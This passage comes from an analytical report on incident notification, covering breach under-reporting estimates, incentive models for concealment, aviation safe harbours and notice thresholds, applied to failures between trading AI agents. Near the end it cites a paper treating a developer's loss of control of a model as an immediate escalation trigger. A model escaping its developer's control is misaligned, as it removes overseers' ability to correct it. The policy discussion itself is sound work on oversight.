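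Firms can also report more when reporting does them little harm. The Dutch data protection authority received 2,300 breach reports in the first quarter of 2017, more than Bisogni and colleagues' estimate for the whole United States in 2015. Bisogni and colleagues suggest that firms over-report as a precaution when the authority keeps the reports private. The higher Dutch count therefore does not show that Dutch firms had worse security.

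### Capture-recapture

Another way to estimate what is missing is to compare lists from different sources. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the police in a region know of 40 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. A firm that repairs infected systems knows of 30, including 12 that the police also know about.

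| | On the repair firm's list | Not on its list |
|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 12 | 28 |
| Not on the police list | 18 | Unknown |

The police know about 12 of the repair firm's 30 cases, or 40%. If they also know about 40% of all attacks, their 40 cases imply that there were 100:

estimated total = police list × repair firm's list ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different attacks, so an estimated 42 are missing from both.

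This works only if being on one list doesn't make an attack more or less likely to be on the other. If the repair firm urges its clients to call the police, the overlap might be 20 and the estimate would fall to 60. If companies hire the firm to keep the police out, the overlap might be six and the estimate would rise to 200. With a third list, researchers can check whether pairs of lists are linked this way and adjust for it.

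In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022 using police reports, the records of a leading incident response firm, and the websites where criminals publish data from victims who refuse to pay. Together, these sources contained 477 different attacks.

| Company size | Attacks on any list | Estimated total | Share on the police list |
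|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 250 employees) | 57 | 138 | 35% |
| Medium (51 to 250) | 88 | 219 | 34% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 2,705 | 11% |

About 41% of the attacks on large companies and 40% of those on medium companies appear on at least one of the three lists. The police knew of only about a third of the attacks. The abstract incorrectly gives the 41% and 40% figures as the shares that companies reported to the police.

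Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable because the number of hidden attacks could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 7,100. The other estimates are more stable but still depend on the model. If the model allows for a link between police reports and the criminals' websites, the estimated number of hidden attacks on large and medium companies roughly doubles. When they left small companies out of the analysis, however, these estimates returned to about their original level.

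A national survey suggests that even more attacks may be hidden. It puts the yearly risk of an attack at 3.2% for large companies and 1.9% for medium ones, while Meurs and colleagues estimate 1.3% and 0.6%. They consider the two sources broadly consistent and note that the survey may include failed attacks and companies affected only by an attack on a supplier.

### Late notices

Some notices that appear to be missing are only late. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) used records from state attorneys general that give the dates of both the breach and the notice. According to UNSW Business School's summary of the research, *Data breach reporting crisis*, delays lengthened after 2017 in the eight states they studied. In California, firms took two quarters to report 65% of the larger breaches from early 2012, and three quarters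 to report the same share of those from late 2021. Larger breaches generally took longer to be reported than small ones.

These delays run from the breach to the notice, so they include both slow detection and slow notification. The letters that Bisogni and colleagues collected from 2014 show how long each took. Firms sent notices an average of 102 days after the breach and 44 days after discovering it, so more than half of the delay came before the firm knew. Firms took about five times as long to notify customers of breaches by insiders as of accidental disclosures. Sometimes most of the delay comes after discovery. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) gives the example of Uber, whose breach of 57 million user records in October 2016 became public in November 2017.

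Changes in reporting delays can distort the count of recent breaches. Suppose 65 breaches from the spring are public by autumn. If firms have reported 65% of the spring's breaches by then, as they usually do, the eventual total will be 100. If they have slowed down and reported only half, the total will be 130, but an analyst who relies on the old pattern will still estimate 100. Avanzi and colleagues warn insurers about this error. After allowing for delays, they found that the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose.

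### Undetected, below the threshold or concealed

A firm that never sends a notice may not have detected the incident, may have judged it below the legal threshold, or may have concealed it. Better logs help with undetected incidents, and a clearer rule helps when firms misjudge the threshold, but neither would do much about a firm that knows it should notify and doesn't. The studies can only partly separate these causes.

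| Study | Undetected | Judged below the threshold | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaaler and Greenwood | No | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Bisogni and colleagues | Indirect evidence from sectors | Partly, from the low-risk exemption | No |
| Meurs and colleagues | Largely ruled out | No | Partly, but only from the police |
| Avanzi and colleagues | Late detection only, mixed with late notice | No | No |

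Comparisons between sectors suggest that some businesses may not detect their breaches. Retailers and other general businesses had the lowest rate of public breaches, between a half and a twelfth of the rate in other sectors. Their notices described only 29 accidental disclosures, when the pattern across all sectors would predict 51. Bisogni and colleagues think many of these businesses have weak controls and don't notice such accidents. The same gap would appear if the businesses noticed the accidents but didn't report them.

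Use of the low-risk exemption gives some idea of how many breaches firms judge to be below the threshold. The estimate combines firms that honestly conclude nobody will be harmed with firms that use the exemption as an excuse, since neither group sends a notice.

Ransomware makes it easier to study companies' decisions not to report attacks, because a company can hardly overlook locked files and a demand for money. If such an attack is missing from police records, the company probably chose not to report it. But it may have told its customers and doubted that the police could help, so a missing report doesn't prove concealment. None of these studies measures how often firms hide breaches from the people affected.

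### Measuring a notification rule for agents

If reports of agent-to-agent failures rise after a notification rule takes effect, companies may be disclosing more, agents may be failing more often, or both. Reports would also rise if developers got better at searching their records, as Anthropic did when it found old incidents in its test runs. A short deadline could also cause a temporary increase by bringing forward reports that would otherwise have arrived months later.

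An evaluation of a reporting rule needs a measure that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report. A marketplace could choose 500 orders at random before the rule and another 500 afterwards, and have outside auditors examine the traces from both sides of each order. Suppose the auditors find 25 failures each time, and the companies had reported 5 of them before the rule and 15 after it. The failure rate would be unchanged, but the share reported would have risen from 20% to 60%. The sample should include completed orders as well as canceled ones, because a completed order can still be a mistake.

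Capture-recapture could estimate the number of hidden agent failures by comparing retailers' reports with suppliers' reports, since both can report the same failure, but a successful notification rule would make the estimate unreliable. Once a retailer warns its supplier, both may report the failure, so the lists overlap more and the estimate falls even if the real number of hidden failures doesn't. Audits, insurance claims or records of returned goods would make a better second list, as long as warnings don't affect which cases they include.

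The count should also distinguish failures from their causes. In Avanzi and colleagues' data, each affected business is a separate event, whereas the database that Vaaler and Greenwood used may list a breach at a shared supplier only once. If one faulty update makes the agents of 50 companies order the wrong quantities, 50 reports help measure the damage, but they all have the same cause.

To learn why reports are missing, auditors need to know what each company knew at the time. A rule for agents could borrow the GDPR's record-keeping duty and require a short, dated note whenever a company decides that a failure falls below the reporting threshold. If auditors later found an unreported failure, the note would show that the company had detected it and why the company didn't report it. Without a note, auditors would have to check internal messages and alerts to tell whether the company missed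 the failure or hid it.

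## Why organizations report or stay silent

An organization whose agent has harmed someone else can report the incident, or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Reporting has a nearly certain cost, while silence costs nothing unless the incident comes to light. Four quantities describe the choice:

- R is the cost of reporting, such as compensation, legal fees and lost business.
- q is the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway.
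- P is the extra penalty for having concealed it.
- B is any benefit that only reporters receive, such as a lower fine.

An organization that reports pays R − B. If exposure also brings the cost R, an organization that stays silent pays q(R + P) on average. Reporting is at least as cheap as silence when:

R − B ≤ q(R + P)

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $2 million and brings no benefit, and a company caught concealing one pays the same $2 million plus a penalty. If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming out, the penalty has to reach $8 million for concealment to cost as much as reporting on average, because 20% of the $10 million total is $2 million. At 60%, a penalty of about $1.33 million is enough. At 5%, it would have to be $38 million, which would bankrupt many companies before they paid it in full. These figures are illustrative.

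Protecting companies that report incidents can replace much of the penalty, but it matters which companies get the protection. Suppose a law cuts the cost of an incident from $2 million to $0.5 million. The law could apply to every company whose incident becomes known, or only to companies that report their own.

| | Penalty needed if q = 0.2 | Penalty needed if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $8 million | $1.33 million |
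| Cost falls to $0.5 million for everyone | $2 million | $0.33 million |
| Cost falls to $0.5 million for reporters only | $0.5 million | None |

A safe harbour that protects every company makes it less damaging to report an incident, but also less damaging to be caught hiding one. It works better if a company loses that protection by staying silent.

If reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million, and being exposed after staying silent would cost the same $2 million plus one maximum penalty under California's SB 53 ($1 million), then staying silent has the lower expected cost unless the chance of exposure is at least two in three.

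For data breaches, most of the cost seems to come from disclosure. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) cites a survey in which the average breach cost a firm $5.4 million. Only about $0.4 million of this went on investigating the breach, which a firm has to pay for even if it tells nobody. Notices, customer support and legal fees came to almost $2 million, and lost business and reputation to more than $3 million. The survey was small, and its figure for lost business is hard to reconcile with the Home Depot study, which found no sign that customers left. But managers act on the losses they expect, and those who have read such a survey will expect large losses.

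The rule leaves out some of what happens inside a company. Many companies obey a notification law simply because it is the law, and privacy lawyers told Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti that firms are well aware of the consequences of breaking it. But the person who decides whether to report may not bear the company's costs. An engineer may fear being fired for a mistake that would cost the company little, and an executive who plans to leave next year may not worry about an incident that could take three years to come out.

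### How agents change the chance of exposure

An agent-to-agent failure leaves records at several companies, which should make it harder to hide. In the soap order, the supplier, the carrier and the developer of the purchasing agent may each hold part of the evidence. If each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the retailer's mistake, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The penalty needed would fall from $8 million to about $2.1 million.

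These chances are probably not independent, and some may be close to zero. The supplier and the carrier have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the developer may prefer not to publicize a fault in its product. If the retailer returns most of the soap and blames a change in demand, the supplier will know about its loss but not about the agent's error. The retailer has little reason to mention the error, even though the supplier has kept a complete trace of its side of the transaction.

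The chance of exposure is even lower when the other organization can't tell whose agent was involved, as at Hugging Face, or doesn't notice the incident. If an operator expects its agent to stay anonymous, no realistic fine will make reporting cheaper than staying silent. Marketplaces that register each agent and keep a copy of its messages could therefore increase reporting more than a larger penalty would.

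### Audits and honest ignorance

A regulator can also raise the chance of exposure by inspecting companies at random. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a regulator that sets the rules for two identical firms that know more about their own breaches than it does. The events run as follows:

1. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. Spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns, and a breach at one firm can spread to the other.
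2. If a firm has a breach, its detection system may miss it. In their examples, it misses 20% of breaches.
3. The firm decides whether to report a breach it has detected, which brings disclosure costs.
4. The regulator audits firms that have reported nothing, choosing them at random. Audits find every breach, and a firm with an unreported breach pays the disclosure costs plus a penalty.

Firms report if the chance of an audit is at least R/(R + P). This is the same as the decision rule above when B is zero and a breach can become known only through an audit. If the regulator never audits, no penalty is large enough to make firms report, because a firm that stays silent never pays it.

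This can require a very large number of audits. If the penalty equals the disclosure costs, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculate that this would mean more than 40,000 audits in Germany, which had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012.

The regulator could audit less often if it raised the penalty, but auditors can't tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Out of 100 breaches at completely honest firms, the firms detect and report 80. With the earlier 20% chance of an audit, auditors find four of the 20 missed breaches, and each of those four firms pays the $8 million penalty for failing to report something it did not know about.

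In Laube and Böhme's model, a firm gains nothing from reporting a breach, because the authority uses the report to advise other firms on how to stop the breach from spreading. They conclude that mandatory reporting makes most sense when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They found no evidence on how good authorities are at this, and call laws that rely on it questionable until such evidence exists.

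Their estimate of the cost to society adds up the firms' costs, so it treats fines as a loss even though the government receives the money. Correcting this would make the laws look better. The estimate also leaves out the cost of carrying out the audits, and including that would make the laws look worse.

Agents that trade with each other probably meet the condition about spreading, since one agent acts on another's output immediately. The condition about the authority matters less when a notice goes directly to the counterparty.

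### Penalties that discourage looking

If heavy penalties apply only to companies that knew about an incident and hid it, companies have a reason not to look for incidents, even though this rule seems fairer. With the same figures, a company that reports pays $2 million, and a company that conceals also pays $2 million on average. A company that never checks its agents pays only $0.4 million on average, because it has a 20% chance of paying the basic $2 million and no risk of the penalty. Raising the penalty for concealment to $50 million would not change what that company pays.

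A law that punishes companies even for incidents they didn't know about can give them a reason to look for incidents. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, which separates spending on detecting breaches from spending on preventing them. In this model, firms with a duty to report spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some ways of enforcing the duty may shift spending back toward prevention. So the objection that reporting duties discourage detection is right about laws that punish companies only for hiding incidents they knew about. It is much weaker against laws that punish every unreported incident, though those laws have the problem of the four honest firms.

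A duty to keep traces and investigate avoids some of both problems. An inspector can check whether a company has kept its agent's traces without having to prove what anyone knew. If inspectors discover missing traces only when an incident comes out, the penalty for not keeping them must be $8 million, as high as the penalty for concealment. Otherwise, a company that expects trouble will save money by keeping no traces. If routine checks would catch missing traces 80% of the time, a $2 million penalty is enough. A marketplace could run such checks with little effort by asking for the traces behind a few random orders each week.

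A company may keep traces that nobody reads, so it also needs a duty to investigate. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the Global Aviation Information Network's guide to encouraging people to report safety problems, describes New Zealand aviation rules that combine such a duty with legal protection. An aircraft owner or organization that notifies the authority of a serious incident must investigate the causes and submit a report within 90 days that includes what it has done to prevent a repeat. The authority can't use the information to prosecute, except in special cases such as a false report or unnecessary danger to others.

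The New Zealand duty begins only once someone has noticed the incident, so it wouldn't apply to a company that never looks for incidents. For agents, a counterparty's question could prompt an investigation. If the supplier asks whether the retailer really wants 1,200 cases, the retailer would have to check its purchasing agent's trace and answer, and could no longer claim it didn't know.

These duties also create risks for companies beyond the cost of storage. Traces may contain customers' confidential information, and a trace that shows a company's error is evidence for anyone who sues it. A duty to keep traces therefore makes an incident both more likely to be exposed and more damaging to the company. Companies are more willing to report an incident that is likely to be exposed anyway, but less willing when reporting would do them more harm.

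### What aviation gives to people who report

Aviation authorities have tried to reduce the drawbacks of reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States send voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing reports of agent incidents, is modeled on that system, according to Axios.

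The reports go to NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licenses as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. The technology newsletter TinyFish attributes the system's more than one million reports to this separation, to the removal of identities before reports enter the database, and to immunity from FAA penalties. It adds that NASA has never revealed a reporter's identity. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still record the violation.

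Organizations can remove identities from reports meant to help others learn, but not from reports meant to warn those affected. For example, a database entry about an unnamed retailer whose agent confused bottles with cases could help other retailers check their agents, but the supplier couldn't use it to work out which order to cancel.

Denmark made aviation incident reporting compulsory as well as protected. Around 2000, people in Danish aviation worried that controllers, fearing punishment, were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together. Pilots' reports had no protection from prosecution or from release to the press. Parliament changed the law, and the new system began in August 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours faces no prosecution or discipline on the basis of the report, while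 one who doesn't report can be fined. Breaching a report's confidentiality is also an offense.

The Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the 15 were all cases of aircraft coming too close together, while the 980 also covered many other kinds of event. Reports of aircraft coming too close roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's international conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Many of the new reports concerned aircraft that might have entered a runway by mistake, and the authority and air traffic controllers acted on them.

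Immunity probably explains part of the increase, but nobody can say how much. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, the list of reportable events grew longer, and managers held briefings to explain the system. There was also no similar country or group of controllers to compare with. Still, aircraft are unlikely to have started coming too close together three times as often, so most of the increase must come from events that people previously didn't report.

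Other aviation bodies set different limits on protection. The rules in this table for the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Alaska Airlines were in force in 2004.

| System | Protection | Time allowed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Waiver of FAA penalties, removal of identities | 10 days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations |
| Denmark | No prosecution or discipline based on the report | 72 hours | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
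| United Kingdom | The authority's assurance that it won't prosecute inadvertent breaches | 96 hours | Gross negligence |
| New Zealand | No prosecution based on the report | 90 days for the investigation | False information, unnecessary danger to others |
| Alaska Airlines | No discipline by the employer | Normally 24 hours | Intentional disregard for safety, repeated errors, crime, substance abuse |

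All of these systems withhold protection for some conduct. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, writes in the foreword to the guide that organizations consider only about 10% of the actions behind bad events blameworthy. If that is right, a safe harbor can exclude reckless behavior and still cover most incidents.

Who makes the promise also matters. New Zealand's aviation authority had decided to act only against recklessness, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offense. The authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report, and it wanted the law changed. A company's lawyers would probably be just as wary of a regulator's informal assurance.

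The Danish system's rule for events involving two parties fits agents especially well. A pilot and a controller often see the same event from different sides, and either may have caused it. If a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the controller keeps the protection only by reporting it too. Neither can rely on the other's silence, because the other has a reason to report. A safe harbour for agent incidents could work the same way. The retailer would lose its protection if the supplier reported the soap order and the retailer did not. Exposure would then be more likely, and the retailer would gain more by reporting.

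Aviation's results may not carry over completely, because its reporting systems protect individuals. A controller who hides a mistake is protecting a job, while a company may also be protecting a product, a share price or a large contract. Immunity for the engineer who reads the traces would help if the engineer feared losing a job, but it would not help a company that expects to lose its biggest customer.

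### What SAFE lacks

SAFE borrows aviation's idea of learning from reports but has no safe harbour. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement, but existing legal and contractual obligations would remain in force. Under the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so someone who sued a member could demand the traces that SAFE requires the member to keep. The draft would also let government agencies attend as "non-controlling observers", which may worry a company regulated by one of them.

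Under the decision rule, the evidence members preserve favors reporting because it makes a concealed incident more likely to come out. But a reporter still faces the full consequences of the incident and gets little that a silent member wouldn't also get. Companies can also avoid the duty by not joining. Those that join are most likely to report near misses, which do little damage to admit, and incidents that the other side has already discovered.

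Better drafting alone could not provide the missing safe harbour, because an industry body can't waive a regulator's fine or stop a company outside the alliance from suing. It could get members to promise not to use one another's warnings as admissions of fault, but wider protection would need legislation.

### Learning and compensation

Protecting incident reports can make companies more open, but it can also make it harder for the people those companies harm to seek compensation. If the retailer's report on the soap order stays confidential, the hospitals that the supplier turned away may never learn why, or that the retailer was involved, so they can't seek compensation from it. But if the hospitals can use the report in court, the retailer has more reason not to write one.

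*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. It finds that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to a regulator that may fine them for the contents. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for industry and another that lets the public report harm and prompt an audit.

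Voluntary reporting systems miss incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary systems in healthcare missed incidents and produced reports too inconsistent to compare. They propose combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, and having an independent agency investigate the most serious cases. Public reporting would also make incidents harder to conceal, because a company can't control what its victims report.

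Separate systems don't settle how much compensation a company should owe. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti study this question for data breaches. In their model, a firm first decides how much to spend on preventing a breach. If a breach happens, the firm decides how much to spend on limiting the damage, for example with prompt notices and credit monitoring, while customers decide how much effort to put into protecting themselves. In simplified form:

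firm's cost = prevention + p × (investigation + damage control + lost reputation + α × customers' losses)

society's cost = prevention + p × (investigation + damage control + lost reputation + customers' losses + customers' effort)

Here p is the chance of a breach, and α is the share of customers' losses that the firm has to pay. If α is zero, the firm ignores those losses and spends too little on prevention. If α is one, customers get all their money back and have no financial reason to freeze their credit files. The cost to society is lowest when α is between zero and one.

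An earlier version of this work, from 2010, examines when mandatory disclosure is optimal. As Laube and Böhme summarize it, disclosure raises firms' costs but can still lower society's costs, because firms invest more in security and customers can act to reduce their losses. Disclosure is worth requiring when these savings exceed the cost of the notices and their consequences. The case for requiring it is therefore strongest when the recipient can prevent most of the loss, as the supplier could on Monday.

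The 2014 model deliberately leaves out concealed breaches. Raising the compensation share α also makes reporting more expensive, so if companies can hide incidents, the best share may be lower than in the model, unless the chance of exposure is high.

The same reasoning applies between businesses. If the retailer has to pay for all losses, the supplier has little reason to question a strange order, and if the retailer pays for none, it has little reason to check its agent's units. One compromise is for the retailer to pay for losses up to the notice, plus any later losses that the supplier could not reasonably have avoided. This gives the retailer a reason to send the notice early and the supplier a reason to act on it.

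A safe harbour could waive only fines and leave compensation in place. Suppose $1.5 million of the retailer's $2 million cost is compensation and the rest is a fine that the law waives for companies that report. If the chance of exposure is 20%, concealment must carry an added penalty of $5.5 million to cost as much as reporting. That penalty would fall to $0.5 million if the safe harbour also removed $1 million of the compensation. If the chance of exposure were 60%, a $0.5 million penalty would be enough even with full compensation. Lawmakers can therefore protect victims' claims without large penalties if incidents are hard to hide. This is another reason to identify agents and preserve traces before offering companies immunity.

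Early notice can also cut the cost without taking anything from the victims. If a warning on Monday limits the damage to $0.5 million, and the same mistake would cost $2 million if it came out after delivery, reporting saves the retailer as much as the strongest safe harbour in the first table. The retailer has much less to gain by reporting once the trucks have left.

Confidentiality could also cover only part of the report. The affected companies need the order number, the time and what to stop, while an exchange that studies failures needs the agent's reasoning and the company's own account of what went wrong. A law could keep that account out of court but leave the original traces available to anyone with a claim. This would protect candid analysis without hiding the facts, though it would reassure companies less than full confidentiality would. The hospitals would benefit only if the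 supplier, which knows who they are, told them they had a claim.

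## Which events should trigger a notice

Penalties and safe harbours affect only the incidents that a rule covers, so a company that wants to stay silent will look first at the threshold for notice. A vague threshold lets it conclude that its incident doesn't count. Existing rules use four kinds of threshold, which differ mainly in what a company must know to apply them.

| Threshold | Question to answer | Rule that uses it | The soap order on Monday |
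|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Has anyone suffered a loss or injury? | Most of California's SB 53 | No notice, because nobody has lost anything yet |
| Risk of harm | How likely is harm, and how serious would it be? | GDPR | Depends on how the retailer judges a risk it can only partly see |
| Unauthorized action | Did the agent do something without permission? | Most of the SAFE draft | Probably no notice, because the agent had permission to buy soap |
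| Near miss | Could the event have caused harm that it didn't cause? | US federal guidance on control incidents | Notice only if someone catches the order in time |

Each kind of trigger can be strict or lenient. For example, a harm threshold could cover any loss or only losses above $1 billion. None of the four would reliably prompt a notice about the soap order on Monday, when the supplier could still avoid most of the loss.

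### The case for a low threshold

The argument for requiring notice of even minor events has three premises:

1. Small failures precede large ones, so hearing about the small ones helps prevent the large ones.
2. The organization that has to send the notice can't see what the counterparty stands to lose.
3. An organization that judges how serious its own incident is will tend to call it minor.

Aviation partly supports the claim about small failures, since the Danish authority acted on the new reports of possible runway mistakes. But most small failures don't lead to anything worse, and a company that hears about one can't tell whether it is a warning sign. A supplier that learns of three unit mix-ups a year will see three unrelated mistakes, while an exchange that collects 5,000 can check whether most came from the same software. So the claim is a good reason to collect small failures somewhere,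 but a weaker reason to tell every counterparty about each one.

The claim that the sender can't see the counterparty's loss is the strongest of the three. When the retailer discovers its mistake, it knows that it ordered too much soap, but not that the supplier has turned away a group of hospitals. The retailer's own loss is a poor guide to the supplier's, since the retailer may be able to return the soap for a small fee. The main exception is an order that the supplier's software automatically refuses, because the retailer's agent receives the refusal and can be fairly sure that the supplier reserved nothing.

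Companies have a reason to call their own incidents minor, but the research on low-risk exemptions in US states can't show how often they do it, because the exemptions also reduce notices when companies judge risk honestly. A low threshold solves the problem only if the test is factual. "Any risk to the counterparty" is a very low threshold, but the company still decides whether there was a risk. SAFE's test of unauthorized access mostly avoids this problem.

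### The case for a high threshold

People who want fewer notices argue that recipients have limited time, that every notice costs money, and that recipients who get too many start ignoring all of them.

The problem of limited time is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a company's monitoring software records 10,000 anomalies a month in its agents' dealings with other companies, such as repeated orders and odd quantities. Only 100 of them matter to a counterparty. The company's test for sending a notice catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

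important events flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90

harmless events flagged = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of notices that matter = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

Even with a small error rate, the test produces more than five false alarms for each real one, because harmless anomalies outnumber important ones by 99 to 1. Spreading the notices over many counterparties doesn't reduce the average number received. If every company uses the same test and sends 585 notices a month, the average company also receives 585. An authority or exchange that collected the notices of 1,000 such companies would receive 585,000 a month.

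A stricter test might catch only 70% of the important events but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It would produce 169 notices, of which 41% matter. Which test works better depends on how many notices the recipients can check:

| | Notices sent | Important events found if recipients check all notices | Important events found if recipients can check only 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 585 | 90 | About 31 |
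| High threshold | 169 | 70 | 70 |

If recipients have time to read only 200 notices and choose them at random, they find fewer than half as many important events under the low threshold as under the high one, even though the low threshold triggers notices for more of them.

Cost is a weaker objection to notices between businesses than to breach letters, which can go to millions of people and require a call center. If sending and checking a notice takes a total of half an hour of staff time at $60 an hour, 585 notices cost $17,550. The 90 important ones would cover that if they prevented an average loss of $195 each, and a mistaken truckload of soap costs far more. Lawyers add to the cost if the company fears that each notice will become evidence against it, but that is a reason to limit how others can use notices rather than to send fewer.

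People may ignore notices when they get too many, but the evidence from breach law is limited. Victims who ignored their letters hadn't necessarily received too many, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is too weak to settle the question. Still, a warehouse clerk who checks five false alarms for each real one will probably become less careful. Software could do some of the checking by matching each notice to an open order and holding the shipment. A false alarm would then delay a delivery instead of taking up a clerk's time.

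### What the GDPR's low threshold produced

The Dutch data protection authority's figures for 2018, summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give an idea of the reports that result from the GDPR's low threshold for notifying the authority.

| Dutch breach notifications, 2018 | |
|---|---|
| Total | 20,881 |
| Personal data sent to the wrong person | 63% |
| Breaches affecting one person | 58% |
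| Breaches affecting more than 100,000 people | 1% |
| Notifications the authority looked into | 14,489 |
| Cases in which it took action | 298 |
| Investigations started | 7 |

The authority looked into more than two-thirds of the notifications but acted on only about 1.4%, usually by explaining the rules in a letter or conversation. The threshold may have been far too low, but some cases could also have needed no further action because the firm had already dealt with the problem, such as a misdirected letter. The total also included some events that weren't breaches. Under an earlier Dutch law, a security flaw could count as a breach if the firm couldn't rule out that someone had used it, and IAPP suspects that firms kept reporting such flaws.

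The low Dutch threshold didn't bring in every breach that firms should have reported either, although it apparently produced thousands of notices about single misdirected letters. Dutch legislators had expected about 66,000 notifications a year, but later debates in parliament suggested that this was too high. Better evidence of missing reports is that people complained to the authority about breaches that the firms responsible had never reported.

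The EU's proposal to raise this threshold is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. Firms currently have to notify the authority "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk", whereas the proposal requires notice only when a breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). This changes both the level of risk and what happens in cases of doubt. If a gym emails a list of its members' phone numbers to the wrong company and can't find out whether anyone there opened it, the gym can't say that a risk is unlikely, so today it must report the breach. Under the proposal it probably wouldn't have to, because it can't say that a high risk is likely.

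*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the member states adopted the high-risk test in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026. They also want each country to have one office that accepts breach reports along with the incident reports that other EU laws require. Each report would then take less work, which weakens one argument for a higher threshold. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations over the final text can begin only after that. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, but Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets and cookie rules, not breach notices.

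The change would probably remove many notifications about misdirected mail. Some incidents that affect only one person would still trigger a notice, because a single medical file sent to an employer can do serious harm. The number of people or dollars involved is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how much an incident matters to those affected.

### Who judges the risk

Under the GDPR, the firm that had the breach decides how risky it was, subject to two checks. The firm must keep a record of every breach, and can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover if it doesn't. If it reports a breach but decides the risk is too low to tell the people concerned, the authority can order it to tell them, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call a second opinion.

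This second opinion depends on the threshold for notifying the authority being lower than the threshold for telling the people affected. The authority currently hears about breaches of ordinary risk, so it can spot one that the firm has underrated. If its threshold rises to high risk, the authority will mostly hear about breaches that the firm already considers serious enough to tell people about. A firm that underrates a breach would then tell neither the people affected nor the authority, and the mistake would be discovered only through an inspection of the firm's records, a complaint or a leak.

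A published list of examples could limit the firm's discretion. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), an earlier draft of the member states' position, would require the EU's data protection authorities to publish a list of circumstances that are likely to create a high risk and a list of those that aren't, and to review both at least every three years. Lists suit data breaches because the same kinds recur, and the authorities know them well after years of notifications. Nobody has seen enough agent-to-agent failures to write a comparable list.

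For agents, it makes more sense for the organization whose agent made the mistake to establish what the agent did, and for the counterparty to decide how much it matters. The retailer would report that its agent confused bottles with cases, without estimating the supplier's loss. The supplier knows its own stock and customers, and has good reason to take its losses seriously. It might exaggerate them when it asks for compensation, but the two companies can settle that dispute after the warning.

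### Triggers that don't wait for harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, consider when an AI incident should trigger an international response, a much more serious decision. They assess each incident against eight criteria, including whether AI helped cause it, how severe the harm is, whether the harm spreads across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. The result is a decision to escalate the incident, send an alert that shares information or offers support, or discard it.

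Most incidents have to cause severe harm before they escalate. Three kinds escalate immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would use such early triggers when three conditions hold:

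- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single organization can see both the source of the danger and the harm it leads to

Because of the last condition, they object to laws that require notice only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but have no way to learn what the thief does with them, while the people harmed don't know about the theft. They argue that in most kinds of AI incident, almost no one except developers can see the danger early, but developers also have the least incentive to report it.

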